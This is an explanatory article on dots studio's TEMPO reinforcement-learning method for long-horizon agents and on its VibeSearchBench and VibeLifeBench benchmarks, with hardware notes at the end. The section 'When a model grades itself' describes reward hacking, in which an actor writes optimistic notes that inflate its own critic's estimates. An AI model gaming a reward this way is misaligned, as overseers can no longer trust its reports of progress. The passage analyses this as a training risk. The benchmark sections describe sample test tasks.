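Under GRPO, the model also learns nothing when all attempts in a group earn the same reward, because every advantage is zero. This happens often on hard tasks. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time will fail every attempt in 77 per cent of groups of five. If each attempt takes ten hours, each of those groups uses fifty hours of agent work without any effect on the model.

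### PPO adds a critic

PPO, an older method, gives credit within an attempt by using a critic. As *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains, the critic estimates how much reward the model can still expect from any point in its text, and it produces the estimates for all points in a single pass. The basic signal for an action is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

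$V(s_t)$ is the critic's estimate before the action, and $V(s_{t+1})$ is its estimate afterward. $r_t$ is any immediate reward for the action, and $\gamma$ can make later rewards count for less. If an action raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.7, it gets a credit of 0.3 (with $\gamma = 1$) even though no reward has arrived yet.

PPO usually adds later changes to this signal, with weights that shrink:

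$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

$\lambda$ determines how much training relies on the critic. When $\lambda$ is 0, only the immediate change in the estimate counts. When $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, the later estimates cancel out, leaving the total reward from that point on minus $V(s_t)$. PPO also limits how much one update can change a token's probability, so a few misleading attempts do less damage.

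This depends on a good critic. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested PPO critics on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They stopped attempts at various points, tried several next actions, and continued from each action several times to see which turned out best. The critics ranked the actions less accurately the further a decision was from the end of the task. Far from the end, where most decisions in a long task fall, their rankings were close to chance.

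One cause may be that a single pass takes the text through a fixed number of layers, so the critic gets no extra steps for a difficult judgement. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained one-pass critics with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size, to evaluate partial solutions to mathematics problems. The larger critics were hardly more accurate, and their accuracy varied widely between training runs. The paper also cites results from complexity theory which suggest that some estimates need more step-by-step computation than a single pass can provide, however large the network. Writing out its reasoning gives the critic those extra steps.

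### What TEMPO changes

TEMPO is short for Test-time-scaled Value Estimation with Macro-step Policy Optimization. According to 字母榜 and van Weelie, it works like this:

1. The model works on the task as the actor for one macro-step, which consists of several rounds of interaction with its environment.
2. The same model becomes the critic and examines the current state. It can reason at length and call tools.
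3. It estimates the reward still to come.
4. Training uses this estimate to update the model, although the attempt is still unfinished.

"Test-time-scaled" means that the critic can improve an estimate by using more computation, for instance by reasoning for longer. The tools may help even more, because a PPO critic receives only the text of the attempt, while a critic with tools could open the caterer's booking and check the date.

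The actor and critic share all their parameters. PPO's critic is often a separate network about as large as the actor, which for dots3-note preview would mean training a second model of 280 billion parameters. Sharing parameters avoids this and lets the model keep the critic's skill after training. When it works on a user's task, it can repeat the same cycle of observing, judging its progress, changing the plan and acting. dots studio uses the word "self-critiquing" for both the critic's role in training and this later behavior.

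Reasoned estimates take a lot of computation. Shan and colleagues' method, GenAC, also uses a reasoning critic and needs about 2.1 times as much computation per round of training as PPO. But GenAC evaluates segments of fairly short mathematical solutions. If a macro-step takes an hour, even a long evaluation at the end adds little to the total computation.

Some evidence also suggests that the breaks between rounds are sensible places to evaluate. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied a critic's estimates in 2,048 attempts by a search agent. In the median attempt, 89.5 per cent of the variation in the estimates came from differences between turns, where a turn is one complete output from the agent, such as a search query. The estimates changed much less while the agent was writing a query than after the results came back.

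Counting time in larger units also gives late events more influence on the credit for early actions. With $\lambda$ at 0.99, an event ten turns later keeps 90 per cent of its weight if the weight shrinks once per turn, but almost none if it shrinks once per token and each turn has 200 tokens.

A macro-step is longer than a turn, so the credit it receives is less precise. If the agent does four useful things and one harmful thing in the same macro-step, all five presumably get the same credit. Shorter macro-steps would separate them better but require more evaluations. The published descriptions do not give the length of dots studio's macro-steps.

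### An example with three macro-steps

The model card, dots studio's *dots 3 note prev*, contains no formula for TEMPO, and neither do the press accounts. The following version is a reconstruction. It applies the usual formula, which Ren and colleagues use for single turns, to macro-steps:

$$A_k = R_k + V_k - V_{k-1}$$

$R_k$ is the reward the agent receives during macro-step $k$, and $V_{k-1}$ and $V_k$ are the critic's estimates before and after that step. After the last macro-step, $V_k$ is zero because no more reward can come.

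Suppose the wedding agent makes five attempts and two succeed. The table shows one of the failures, with invented numbers. It leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation to make the comparison easier.

| Macro-step | Estimate before | Estimate after | Reward | Macro-step advantage | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finds a good venue | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| 2. Books the caterer for the wrong day | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
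| 3. Tries to move the booking and fails | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

GRPO discourages all three macro-steps equally. The macro-step formula encourages the venue search and discourages the wrong booking most. It can also encourage the search as soon as the first macro-step ends, many hours before the plan fails. If all five attempts had failed, GRPO would have given no signal, but the macro-step formula's three advantages would not have changed.

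The macro-step advantages add up to −0.4, which is the final reward of 0 minus the first estimate of 0.4. The estimates in between cancel out. If the critic had overrated the venue and raised its estimate to 0.9, the first macro-step would have received +0.5 and the second −0.7, but the total would still be −0.4. In a finished attempt, a wrong estimate in the middle therefore moves credit between macro-steps without changing the total. In an unfinished attempt, nothing has yet offset the extra 0.2.

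### Training the critic

According to 字母榜, TEMPO also trains the model to evaluate itself accurately, and more accurate estimates make the rest of the training more stable. The article does not explain how dots studio rewards a good estimate, but GenAC shows one way to do it.

GenAC's critic reads a mathematics problem and a partial solution, reasons about them, and gives the chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10. Dividing by 10 gives an estimate $\hat{v}$ between 0 and 1. The actual result, $r$, is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The critic then receives its own reward:

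$$1 - (r - \hat{v})^2$$

The critic does best on average by giving the true probability. If the actor succeeds from a given point 30 per cent of the time, an estimate of 0.3 earns an average of 0.79, while an optimistic estimate of 0.8 earns only 0.54.

Before this training, an 8-billion-parameter model judged partial solutions written by the same model with a mean squared error of 0.299. Always answering 0.5 would have done better, with an error of at most 0.25, so a model evidently can't judge its progress well just because it did the work itself. Imitating evaluations written by GPT-5 reduced the error to 0.137, and training on actual results then reduced it to 0.051.

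GPT-5, a much stronger model, had an error of 0.129 on the same task. It could probably tell whether the mathematics was correct, but a critic must also predict what a particular actor will do next. A half-finished proof is more likely to end up correct if a strong mathematician is going to finish it. The critic therefore needs continual retraining as the actor improves.

The same applies to TEMPO, but on a ten-hour task the actual result arrives late. The critic could learn from that result when it arrives, or sooner from its own next estimate. In the example, the fall from 0.7 to 0.2 suggests that 0.7 may have been too high. Learning from the next estimate is faster, but it partly trains the critic on its own estimates, which may be wrong.

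### When a model grades itself

字母榜 compares the arrangement to a runner who times his own race, though the critic's scores in TEMPO are more subjective than a stopwatch reading.

An agent that misread the date on the caterer's confirmation may well misread it again as the critic. The estimate then stays high, and training doesn't discourage the mistake. The actor can also learn to produce states that only look promising. On a long task, the critic must rely partly on the actor's notes, and a note that all bookings are confirmed may raise the estimate whether or not it is true. If training rewards optimistic notes, the actor will write more of them. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen without any intention to deceive.

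A paper from April 2026 reports evidence that self-grading can go wrong in this way. It studies models that keep learning from questions without known answers, and finds that with earlier methods of this kind, the models soon stopped improving. Without an outside check, the reward signal drifted as the model changed, and the answers became less varied. The paper's remedy is to recalibrate the critic periodically on questions with known answers. Its method is also called *TEMPO*, but is unrelated to dots studio's. A third TEMPO, from *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025), has no critic and estimates values by comparing attempts that begin with the same text.

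Shan and colleagues are more optimistic about critics, arguing that they resist reward hacking because training uses their estimates only as a baseline to compare the real reward with. A wrong baseline makes training noisier but does not change which behaviour earns the most on average. This argument fits GenAC, which sets $\lambda$ to 1 and so always includes the final reward. It does not apply to TEMPO's early updates, which use the critic's new estimate in place of a reward that has not arrived.

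TEMPO has some protection against errors by the critic. If dots studio also trains the critic on final results, an overly optimistic critic will lose reward when attempts fail. The critic can also use tools to check facts outside the actor's notes. The strength of these protections depends on how many attempts reach a final result and how often the critic uses its tools. Dots studio does not appear to have published either figure.

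Two other methods add safeguards that TEMPO could adopt. SCALE, Liu and colleagues' method, gives a critic less influence when its predictions are poor. The critic predicts the probability of success, and SCALE compares its error with that of always predicting the average success rate. If the critic does no better, these predictions have no effect on training. If its squared error is half as large and its predictions are right on average, they get a quarter of their full weight, because SCALE multiplies two measures of reliability that are each one half in this case. Training also uses an ordinary PPO signal throughout.

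*FOCUS* (2026) checks the critic by experiment. It returns to intermediate states of an attempt, lets the model continue from there, and combines the critic's estimate with the observed outcome. This is probably the more convincing check, but it only works if the agent can resume from an earlier state. That is easy in a computer game but impossible with a real florist, so a lab would have to simulate the florist.

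### What dots studio's comparison shows

According to dots studio, TEMPO scored on average 31.5 per cent higher on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games, than the checkpoint from which training started, and 20.6 per cent higher than GRPO. Van Weelie found these figures only in a chart caption, with no mention of how many training runs there were or how much their results varied.

If both figures are relative increases in the same score, GRPO improved the starting checkpoint by about 9 per cent, and TEMPO improved it by roughly three and a half times as much. The difference in points depends on which score was used, which is unclear. TEMPO beat GRPO by 1.2 points if the score was the preview's main result of 6.9 per cent, or by six points if it was the roughly 35 per cent in the lab's cost chart. Solving one more of the 25 public games perfectly adds 4 points, so a lead of 1.2 points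 could easily be luck.

Results for GRPO can vary a lot between papers. Liu and colleagues list a success rate of 56.8 per cent on WebShop for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with GRPO, while Huo and colleagues list 71.4 per cent for the same method, model and benchmark. The settings presumably differed, but the second figure is 26 per cent higher than the first, a larger gap than the one between TEMPO and GRPO. Without the training settings, readers cannot tell how strong dots studio's version of GRPO was.

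A fair comparison would also give both methods the same amount of computing. TEMPO uses some of its computing for the critic's reasoning, which GRPO could use for more attempts. Testing the parts of TEMPO separately would help show whether the gain comes from the macro-steps, the critic's reasoning or the critic's tools, so that a lab could decide which to copy if it wanted only one.

字母榜 reports that agents trained with the baseline methods stopped gaining points after many turns, while those trained with TEMPO kept improving, as one would expect if TEMPO assigns credit better late in an attempt. The article also describes a run of the card game *Slay the Spire 2* in which the preview reached level 33 without having trained on the game or anything similar. There is no comparable run by a model trained with GRPO, so the run is weak evidence about the training method.

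The full technical report was due within a week of the release but had not appeared by 17 August, according to van Weelie. No later paper on the method seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Other ways to give credit earlier

Several other research groups worked on the same problem in 2026, some without using a critic. EFCA, a method from Huo and colleagues, scores actions using the environment's replies. In ALFWorld, the reply "Nothing happens" counts against an action, while "You open ..." counts in its favour. EFCA also penalises an agent whose last few actions all failed. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reached a success rate of 95.3 per cent on ALFWorld, compared with 77.9 per cent for GRPO. This relative gain of 22 per cent is slightly larger than TEMPO's on ARC-AGI-3, and EFCA is a much simpler method. But ALFWorld is an easier test, with at most 50 steps per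 attempt, and its replies make progress unusually easy to recognise.

*TRACE* (2026) measures progress by comparing how probable a separate model finds the correct answer before and after each tool call. A rise in probability counts as progress. The separate model's parameters stay fixed, so it is less likely to drift together with the actor. But the method needs a correct answer to compare with, so it suits searching for a fact better than open-ended tasks such as planning a wedding.

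*Marathoner* (2026) keeps GRPO and adds a bonus for useful work late in an attempt, so that the model learns to keep making progress. It also trains the model in several harnesses so that its skills don't depend on any one of them.

| Method | How it judges an unfinished attempt | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| TEMPO (dots studio) | The model itself reasons and uses tools | A model that can judge its own work |
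| GenAC (Shan and colleagues) | A separate critic reasons before giving an estimate | Results to train on and about twice PPO's computation |
| SCALE (Liu and colleagues) | A critic also predicts the chance of success | A clear definition of success |
| *FOCUS* | A critic's estimates are combined with real continuations | An environment that can return to an earlier state |
| EFCA (Huo and colleagues) | Simple rules interpret the environment's replies | Replies that reveal progress |
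| *TRACE* | A fixed model predicts the correct answer | A known correct answer |
| *Marathoner* | A bonus rewards useful late work | A way to recognise such work |

Reasoning critics have had only modest success so far. GenAC averaged 51.9 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, against 50.2 for GRPO. Its critic chose the better of two continuations 71 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a one-pass critic and 50 for guessing. With eight continuations, it chose the best one 33 per cent of the time, compared with 20 for the one-pass critic. The critic had no tools, and the solutions were much shorter than a ten-hour task.

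For rednote's purposes, TEMPO has the advantage that its critic needs neither a known answer nor an environment that signals progress. It could check the bookings in a half-finished wedding plan and find that the caterer is coming on the wrong day. The simpler methods would often have no signal to train on in such a case. They would be better for tasks where the environment or a known answer already shows whether the agent is making progress, because they use less compute and rely less on the model's assessment of its own work.

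## How well do models handle long everyday tasks?

Even the best models do badly on dots studio's two tests of long everyday tasks. Claude Opus 5 led both in August 2026, scoring 31.14 out of 100 on VibeSearchBench, in which an agent searches the web for a user whose wishes emerge gradually, and 32.5 on VibeLifeBench, in which an agent manages someone's affairs over several simulated weeks. dots studio does not appear to have published a score for dots3-note preview on either test.

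### Why a wedding is harder than a mathematics problem

*VibeSearchBench* (2026), a paper by dots studio and its partner UniPat AI, argues that in most real searches, people see some results, discover what they want and change the request. A couple planning a wedding, for example, may not know that they dislike hotel ballrooms until they have seen three. Older tests put every condition into the first message. The paper suggests that this is one reason why models get ever higher scores on search tests while users still complain that the results miss the point.

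In most coding tests, the files also change only when the agent edits them. An agent planning a wedding has to recheck hotel prices without being asked, because they can change while it works. 字母榜 points out that a plan for a wedding or a holiday can't be marked simply as right or wrong.

Much of a wedding plan can be checked almost like a computer program, though matters of taste can't. For example, it's possible to check whether the caterer is booked for the right day and whether the total is within budget. Both of the lab's tests turn a vague task into dozens or hundreds of definite facts like these, so they measure the parts of everyday life that have right answers, and not whether the couple enjoyed the wedding.

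### VibeSearchBench: a user with hidden wishes

dots studio released VibeSearchBench in May 2026. It has 200 tasks in 20 domains, half of them in Chinese and half in English. The Pro subset contains 100 tasks from five professional domains, and the Daily subset contains 100 from 15 areas of daily life. Experts wrote a scenario and a reference answer for each task, and two other experts had to approve it.

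ByteDance's model Seed 2.0 Pro plays the user. It follows a script that lists the user's needs in a fixed order, each with a condition that the agent must meet before the simulated user reveals it. In one Daily task, the user is a freelance designer who reviews the art in video games and at first asks only for good new games. Once the agent recommends a few, the designer adds that they must have come out in 2025. In later messages, the designer also requires that the games rank high on that year's list from Steam, a games shop, have no in-app purchases and use an engine licensed from another company.

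The designer also wants developers that employ their own artists, but mentions this only if the agent asks about the developers' teams or how they produce their art. If the agent never asks, the designer keeps discussing the current list and doesn't reveal the remaining wishes. The simulated user dismisses questions outside the script.

This is a sensible way to test whether an agent asks good questions, but a scripted user can behave less naturally than a real person. The designer's next hidden wish is for art teams that won or were nominated for a DICE Award, a games industry prize, before 2025. A real customer who cared about that would probably mention it, and few shop assistants would think to ask.

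The example also contains a mistake. The designer asks the agent to "filter out" games with large and medium budgets, but the script continues only if the agent keeps those games and removes the others. This may be a translation error, since the Chinese 筛选出 means "select" but is easy to mistranslate as "filter out". An agent that takes the English literally may get stuck. One faulty task out of 200 would hardly matter, but two reviewers missed this mistake, and the paper uses the task as an illustration.

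### How a conversation becomes an F1 score

At the end, the agent has to write down what it found as triples, which are short statements with three parts, such as "Kingdom Come: Deliverance II / developed by / Warhorse Studios". The experts' reference answer contains 298 triples on average. A language model acts as judge and decides which of them the agent's answer covers, even if the wording differs. The score combines two shares:

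$$P = \frac{\text{agent's triples that help cover the reference}}{\text{all the agent's triples}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{reference triples covered}}{\text{all reference triples}}$$

$P$ is the precision and $R$ the recall. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the reference has 200 triples. One agent returns 300, of which 75 are useful and cover 70 of the 200. Its precision is 25 per cent and its recall is 35 per cent, so its F1 is 29.2. Another agent returns only 40, of which 36 are useful and cover 36 of the 200. Its precision is 90 per cent and its recall is 18 per cent, so its F1 is 30. The scores are nearly the same, but the first agent's user has to sort through 225 useless triples, while the second agent's user gets a short, reliable answer that leaves out most of the facts. An F1 of 30 therefore doesn't mean that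 30 per cent of the answer is correct.

A true statement also lowers precision if it matches nothing in the reference. Subjective assessments were counted as invalid especially often, in 95 to 99 per cent of cases, but a buyer may want an opinion on whether a game is worth its price.

The judge seems reliable, since three different judge models agreed with human experts on more than 98.5 per cent of decisions about whether the answer covered a reference triple, in a sample of 50 conversations. But that agreement does not show that the reference contains what a user would need. Some of its triples only organise the subject, for example by dividing the history of calculus into subtopics. Even the best model covered none of the triples for some organising relations, though it covered all of them for some factual ones.

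### What the search results show

*VibeSearchBench* tested seven models in two harnesses. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. OpenClaw is a fuller agent program that many people use as a personal assistant. These are the average results in OpenClaw:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 on Pro | F1 on Daily | F1 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.9 | 37.0 | 32.6 | 28.0 | 30.3 |
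| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25.4 | 33.3 | 29.1 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28.2 | 26.6 | 27.4 | 24.9 | 26.2 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 28.5 | 24.8 | 25.8 | 24.6 | 25.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.4 | 20.2 | 21.7 | 25.5 | 23.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 23.0 | 25.4 | 24.4 | 21.8 | 23.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.4 | 24.3 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 21.9 |

Each model attempted every task three times. With ReAct, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 29.8 on the Pro subset, and its best result was 34.5. The paper reports that best results are usually four to six points above the average. Most neighbouring models in the table are closer than that, so comparing one model's best result with another's average could easily reverse their order.

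Most models did worse on daily life than on professional subjects. According to the paper, this is because everyday information is spread over more web pages, with 0.54 source pages per triple compared with 0.42 for professional subjects. The result fits rednote's argument, though the gap in scores is only a few points and Gemini did better on daily life.

Almost no conversation reached the end of the user's script, which suggests that the agents left many of the user's wishes undiscovered. The test also limited the context window to 256,000 tokens, and in ReAct a model about to exceed this limit had to summarise its work and continue from the summary. Attempts with such a summary scored 8 to 12 points lower. Lost information is a likely cause, but difficult tasks also lead to longer conversations and would lower the scores anyway. dots3-note preview can take in twice as many tokens and might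 need fewer summaries if the test allowed it to use them all.

Better harnesses helped surprisingly little. Giving Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.5 helper agents raised the number of tool calls by 82 to 129 per cent but changed F1 by at most about 1.5 points, sometimes for the worse. Memory files had no clear benefit either, but better memory helped a great deal on ARC-AGI-3. The difference makes sense because an agent can't store a user's wishes in memory if it never asks about them.

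Claude Opus 5's later score of 31.14 comes from rednote's August press release, which does not name the harness. If it was OpenClaw, the gain over Opus 4.6 is less than one point. Yet Opus 5 was far ahead of even Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3. Perhaps models have not become much better at finding out what people want. Or perhaps nobody could score much higher, because there are many good answers and the reference contains only one expert's selection of facts. Scores from skilled human researchers would help decide between these explanations.

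### VibeLifeBench: changes that nobody announces

*VibeLifeBench* (2026), a paper by dots studio and Evolvent AI, describes 200 tasks in ten domains: travel, finance, litigation, renovation, careers, fitness, exam preparation, renting, shopping and team building. Half of the tasks cover at least 29 simulated days, and the longest covers about 111.

The agent has 288 tools across 22 mock services, which imitate email, calendars, banks, airlines, maps and so on. Everything runs offline, so each model starts from the same data and faces the same events.

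A simulated clock moves the task forward in stages, typically 24 of them. A quiet fortnight may take up one stage and a busy day of departure several. There are four kinds of event:

- **User messages** (30 per cent of events) come from the person the agent is helping, or from a companion.
- **World observations** (24 per cent) are reports from outside services, such as a new visa rule.
- **Notifications** (26 per cent) include reminders and alerts.
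- **Mutations** (20 per cent) change the data in a service without telling the agent. A flight that was on time yesterday is now delayed.

The first three give the agent a turn to act, but a mutation does not, so the agent discovers the delayed flight only if it checks the booking during a turn it received for another reason. "Proactive" here means looking beyond the latest message. The test does not measure whether an agent left alone for a week would start work by itself.

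Programs do the marking. They look at the bookings, files, emails and replies that the agent has produced, and ignore its private reasoning. If $c_i$ is 1 when the agent passes check $i$ and 0 when it fails, and $w_i$ is the weight of the check, the score is

$$S = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

There are 12,261 checks, with a median of 58 per task. About 81 per cent concern one stage, such as whether the agent passed on a visa change when it was announced. The others, which have 27 per cent of the total weight, cover the whole task or its final state, for instance whether spending stayed within the budget.

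In a task with 58 checks, an average check from the second group is worth about 2.4 points out of 100, and an average single-stage check about 1.6. These averages don't support the paper's claim that one serious failure lowers the score more than many routine ones, though some safety checks may weigh much more. Even so, because the score is a sum, an agent could in principle send a passport number to a fraudster and still score well, even though few people would keep using it after that.

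### An example: three weeks in Japan

In the task that the paper describes most fully, the agent helps Li Wei, a product manager from Shanghai, take her parents to Japan for 20 days on a strict budget of 60,000 yuan. The task runs from 17 April to 16 May 2026, and she sends only seven messages in that time.

The agent receives several files at the start. They mention that her father needs insulin and cannot skip meals, and that her mother's passport expires on 8 November. They also set limits. The agent may make refundable bookings within the budget, but must ask before any single payment above 5,000 yuan. It must never make medical decisions or put passport numbers in the text of an email. Some of the events are:

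| Date | What happens | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Li Wei gives the route and the budget | Ask questions and reserve dates in the calendar |
| 18 April | A fraudulent email demanding a visa fee silently appears in the inbox | Recognise the fraud and refuse to pay |
| 19 April | The airline switches to a different aircraft | Choose the seats again |
| 23 April | A travel pass turns out to be cheaper on site | Nothing |
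| 26 April | Li Wei wants every booking finished that day | Complete the bookings |
| 27–28 April | Forecasters become confident that a typhoon will hit the Kansai region on 11–12 May | Propose a new plan and wait for approval |
| 16 May | The flight home is more than four hours late | Tell Li Wei, get meal vouchers and finish the accounts |

The seven models tested in the paper made many of the same mistakes. They did not choose new seats, save an alternative plan for the typhoon or keep a running total of the costs. They also did not mention the mother's passport before choosing flights.

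The paper adds that no run refused the fraudulent email, but it does not report that any model paid. The most important checks usually look for a lasting record, so an agent that ignored the email may also have failed.

The passport problem seems to rest on a miscalculation. The rule in the task requires six months' validity from the date of entry. A 20-day trip that ends on 16 May begins in late April, when the mother's passport still has more than six months left. The passport falls short only if the six months are counted from the journey home. An agent that applied the rule correctly would have reported no problem and lost points. However, the simulated visa system rejects the passport on 21 April, so an early warning would still have been useful to Li Wei.

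### Claude Opus 5 leads with a third of the points

*VibeLifeBench* ran each model three times on every task, in the OpenClaw harness and at the model's strongest reasoning setting. The last two columns show each task's best and worst attempts, averaged over all tasks:

| Model | Average | Best of three | Worst of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.5 | 41.2 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.1 | 38.8 | 21.5 |
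| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 27.5 | 35.6 | 20.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.5 | 34.3 | 20.3 |
| GLM 5.2 | 25.4 | 29.9 | 20.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 22.6 | 27.1 | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1 | 24.7 | 17.7 |

rednote's press release gives the top score as 0.325, which is the same result on a scale from 0 to 1. The stronger models were also the less consistent ones. Someone relying on Opus 5 could get a much better or worse assistant from one attempt to the next.

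Scores varied widely by domain. Opus 5 scored 51 on shopping, 46 on renovation and 41 on travel, but only 25 on renting and 22 on team building. Travel and renovation, two of rednote's main examples of difficult tasks, are therefore among the three easiest domains in its test.

All seven models also did worse later in a task. Opus 5 passed 52 per cent of the single-stage checks in the first third of the timeline and 38 per cent in the last. Yet tasks that covered more days were no harder overall. The paper concludes that agents struggle to keep up with a growing set of commitments. This is plausible, but the later checks may also be harder in themselves.

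The harness is unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores. InternLM's *WildClawBench*, another agent benchmark, also uses OpenClaw, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 64.7 per cent on it, compared with 27.5 per cent on VibeLifeBench. The tasks differ, but the model can work in OpenClaw.

The scoring method partly explains this. Opus 5 passed about 42 per cent of all checks but earned only 32.5 per cent of the points, because it tended to fail the checks worth more points. Hardly any model passed the checks that require a key booking or a lasting record that connects several stages. A missing booking is a real failure, but a missing record may be less serious if the agent kept the same information in another form.

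### Are there 200 tasks or 20?

The paper describes 200 tasks and 12,261 checks, while rednote's press release mentions 20 tasks and 1,247 checks. 字母榜 also reports 20 tasks. The 20 tasks are most likely a sample or an early version of the full set, since both versions have almost the same number of checks per task (61 and 62). A misreading of "20 tasks in each of ten domains" would not explain the smaller number of checks.

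The score of 0.325 is probably for the full set, because Opus 5 would be unlikely to get exactly the same score on two sets of such different sizes. The press release seems to pair the score from one version with the description of the other.

The difference affects how much the ranking means. A model's score on the same task typically varies by about ten points between attempts. With three attempts at each of 200 tasks, this variation mostly averages out, and a 2.4-point lead like Opus 5's over GPT-5.5 is unlikely to be luck. With only 20 tasks, a lead of that size could easily be due to chance.

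### No known pass mark

The press release reports that all seven models fell below the "passing threshold" on VibeLifeBench, but the paper does not define one. rednote may have had in mind 60 out of 100, a common passing mark in Chinese schools, but that score is hard to interpret because no human assistant has taken the test. A careful person would presumably notice the fraudulent email and the delayed flight, but might forget to update the expense log at each stage. All seven models would be far from competent if good human assistants scored 90, but Opus 5 would be fairly close if they scored 45.

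rednote also has an interest in the result. It argues that the industry neglects everyday tasks, and low scores for the best models support its case. Van Weelie observes that a lab that publishes a test alongside its model is signalling which ability it wants people to judge. Such a lab can also train its model on similar tasks more easily than its competitors can. In rednote's favour, the published rankings put competitors' models first and make no claim for its own.

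The earlier *VitaBench* tests agents on food delivery, in-store shopping and travel bookings, with 66 tools, so 字母榜 goes too far in suggesting that nobody had previously offered a common measure for long real-life tasks. Epoch AI also describes *CL-bench Life*, a test from Tencent and Fudan University in which models must learn from everyday messages, fragmented notes and records of people's activities. It has 405 tasks and 5,348 marking criteria. VibeLifeBench differs mainly in running for simulated weeks and changing the simulated world without notice, though its paper lists two tests of office work, ClawMark and ClawArena, that at least partly share these features.

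### Where is dots3-note preview in the rankings?

The preview is not among the seven models in either paper. VibeSearchBench came out three months before the preview, but VibeLifeBench came out in the same month. Neither rednote's press release nor the results on dots studio's model card include a score for it on either test. The omission is strange because the lab presents the model as progress towards long real-world tasks. The lab may have run out of time, wanted to avoid marking its own work or disliked the result.

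Seven quite different models scored between 21 and 33 on VibeLifeBench, so a score in the twenties is a reasonable guess for the preview. Its weak result on Toolathlon, the test with several applications, gives little reason to expect more. Understanding images may not help much either, because the search tools in VibeSearchBench return text, although rednote is right that everyday tasks involve floor plans, screenshots and voice memos.

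dots studio's launch demonstrations do not fill the gap. They involve, among other things, a refrigerator, a floor plan and an app for visionOS, the operating system of Apple's headset. Like the published ARC-AGI-3 run, they are examples that the developer selected. They can show that the model is able to do something at least once, but people who want help with a renovation also need to know how often it fails, and whether it would notice in the third week that the refrigerator's delivery date had changed.

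## What does it take to run?

The smaller official version of dots3-note preview needs about 300 GB of fast memory, which in practice means a server with eight data-centre GPUs. An independent developer has compressed the model to run on two small desktop machines, and has made an even smaller version for Macs. People without such hardware could use the preview through a free online service from August, but that service may have ended.

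### Why every expert has to be in memory

Keeping the routed experts on a disk and loading only those each token needs would be very slow. A token uses eight of the 256 routed experts in each of the 45 layers. Those 360 experts have 8.5 billion parameters, or 8.5 GB at one byte each. A fast solid-state drive reads about 7 GB per second, so the model would generate less than one token a second if it had to fetch them all for each token. A data-centre GPU reads its own memory several hundred times as fast.

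Keeping only the most popular experts in memory could help a single user, but not a busy server. If all experts are equally popular, the share of a layer's routed experts that at least one of $n$ tokens needs is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{8}{256}\right)^n.$$

One token uses 3 per cent of the experts, 32 tokens together use 64 per cent, and 100 use 96 per cent. A server that answers many people at once therefore uses nearly all the experts at every step.

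### One byte or two per parameter

The BF16 checkpoint takes 576.9 GB, at two bytes per parameter. vLLM's recipe allows 692 GB of GPU memory because the server also needs room for its calculations and the text it is processing.

FP8 uses one byte per parameter, so the checkpoint should take about 288 GB. JANGQ-AI, the developer of the compressed versions, gives its size as 278 GiB (298.5 GB). Most of the extra 10 GB comes from the encoders, which stay in BF16 and take 7.8 GB more than they would in FP8. According to JANGQ-AI, the FP8 weights differ from the BF16 ones by about 2.7 per cent. An error of this size usually has little effect on a model's answers.

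Split evenly across eight 80 GB GPUs, the FP8 checkpoint takes up about 37 GB on each. vLLM's recipe uses up to 90 per cent of a GPU's memory, or 72 GB, which leaves about 35 GB per GPU. Four GPUs would be too few, since 90 per cent of their combined memory is 288 GB, less than the weights need. Six would have room, but servers usually come with four or eight, and the model's 256 experts do not divide evenly by six.

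The BF16 checkpoint would put 72.1 GB of weights on each of the eight GPUs, slightly more than the 90 per cent limit allows. vLLM raises the limit to 95 per cent for BF16, but its budget of 692 GB still requires larger GPUs. SGLang's recipes use NVIDIA's H200, which has 141 GB. Eight H200s provide 1,128 GB, enough for either checkpoint.

### Room for a long conversation

The remaining memory has to hold the KV cache, which JANGQ-AI estimates at about 7.9 GB for a full context. vLLM's recommended set-up splits the attention heads across the GPUs, but all heads use the same compressed vectors, so each GPU probably needs its own copy of the cache. Even then, 35 GB per GPU would in theory be enough for four full-length conversations.

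vLLM's recipe nevertheless accepts at most 262,144 tokens, half the advertised window. vLLM has validated this limit, and tells users to check how much memory is left for the cache before raising it. The program will not start if the cache cannot hold one request of the maximum length, so a lower limit lets the recipe work on more machines. To save temporary memory, the recipe also processes at most 8,192 tokens at once. A prompt of 262,144 tokens therefore goes through the model in at least 32 portions.

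SGLang's guide sets the limit to the full 524,288 tokens. In SGLang, this setting only caps the length of requests the server accepts and does not reserve memory for them. The server may therefore still run out of cache space on a long request, especially if other users' conversations already occupy much of it.

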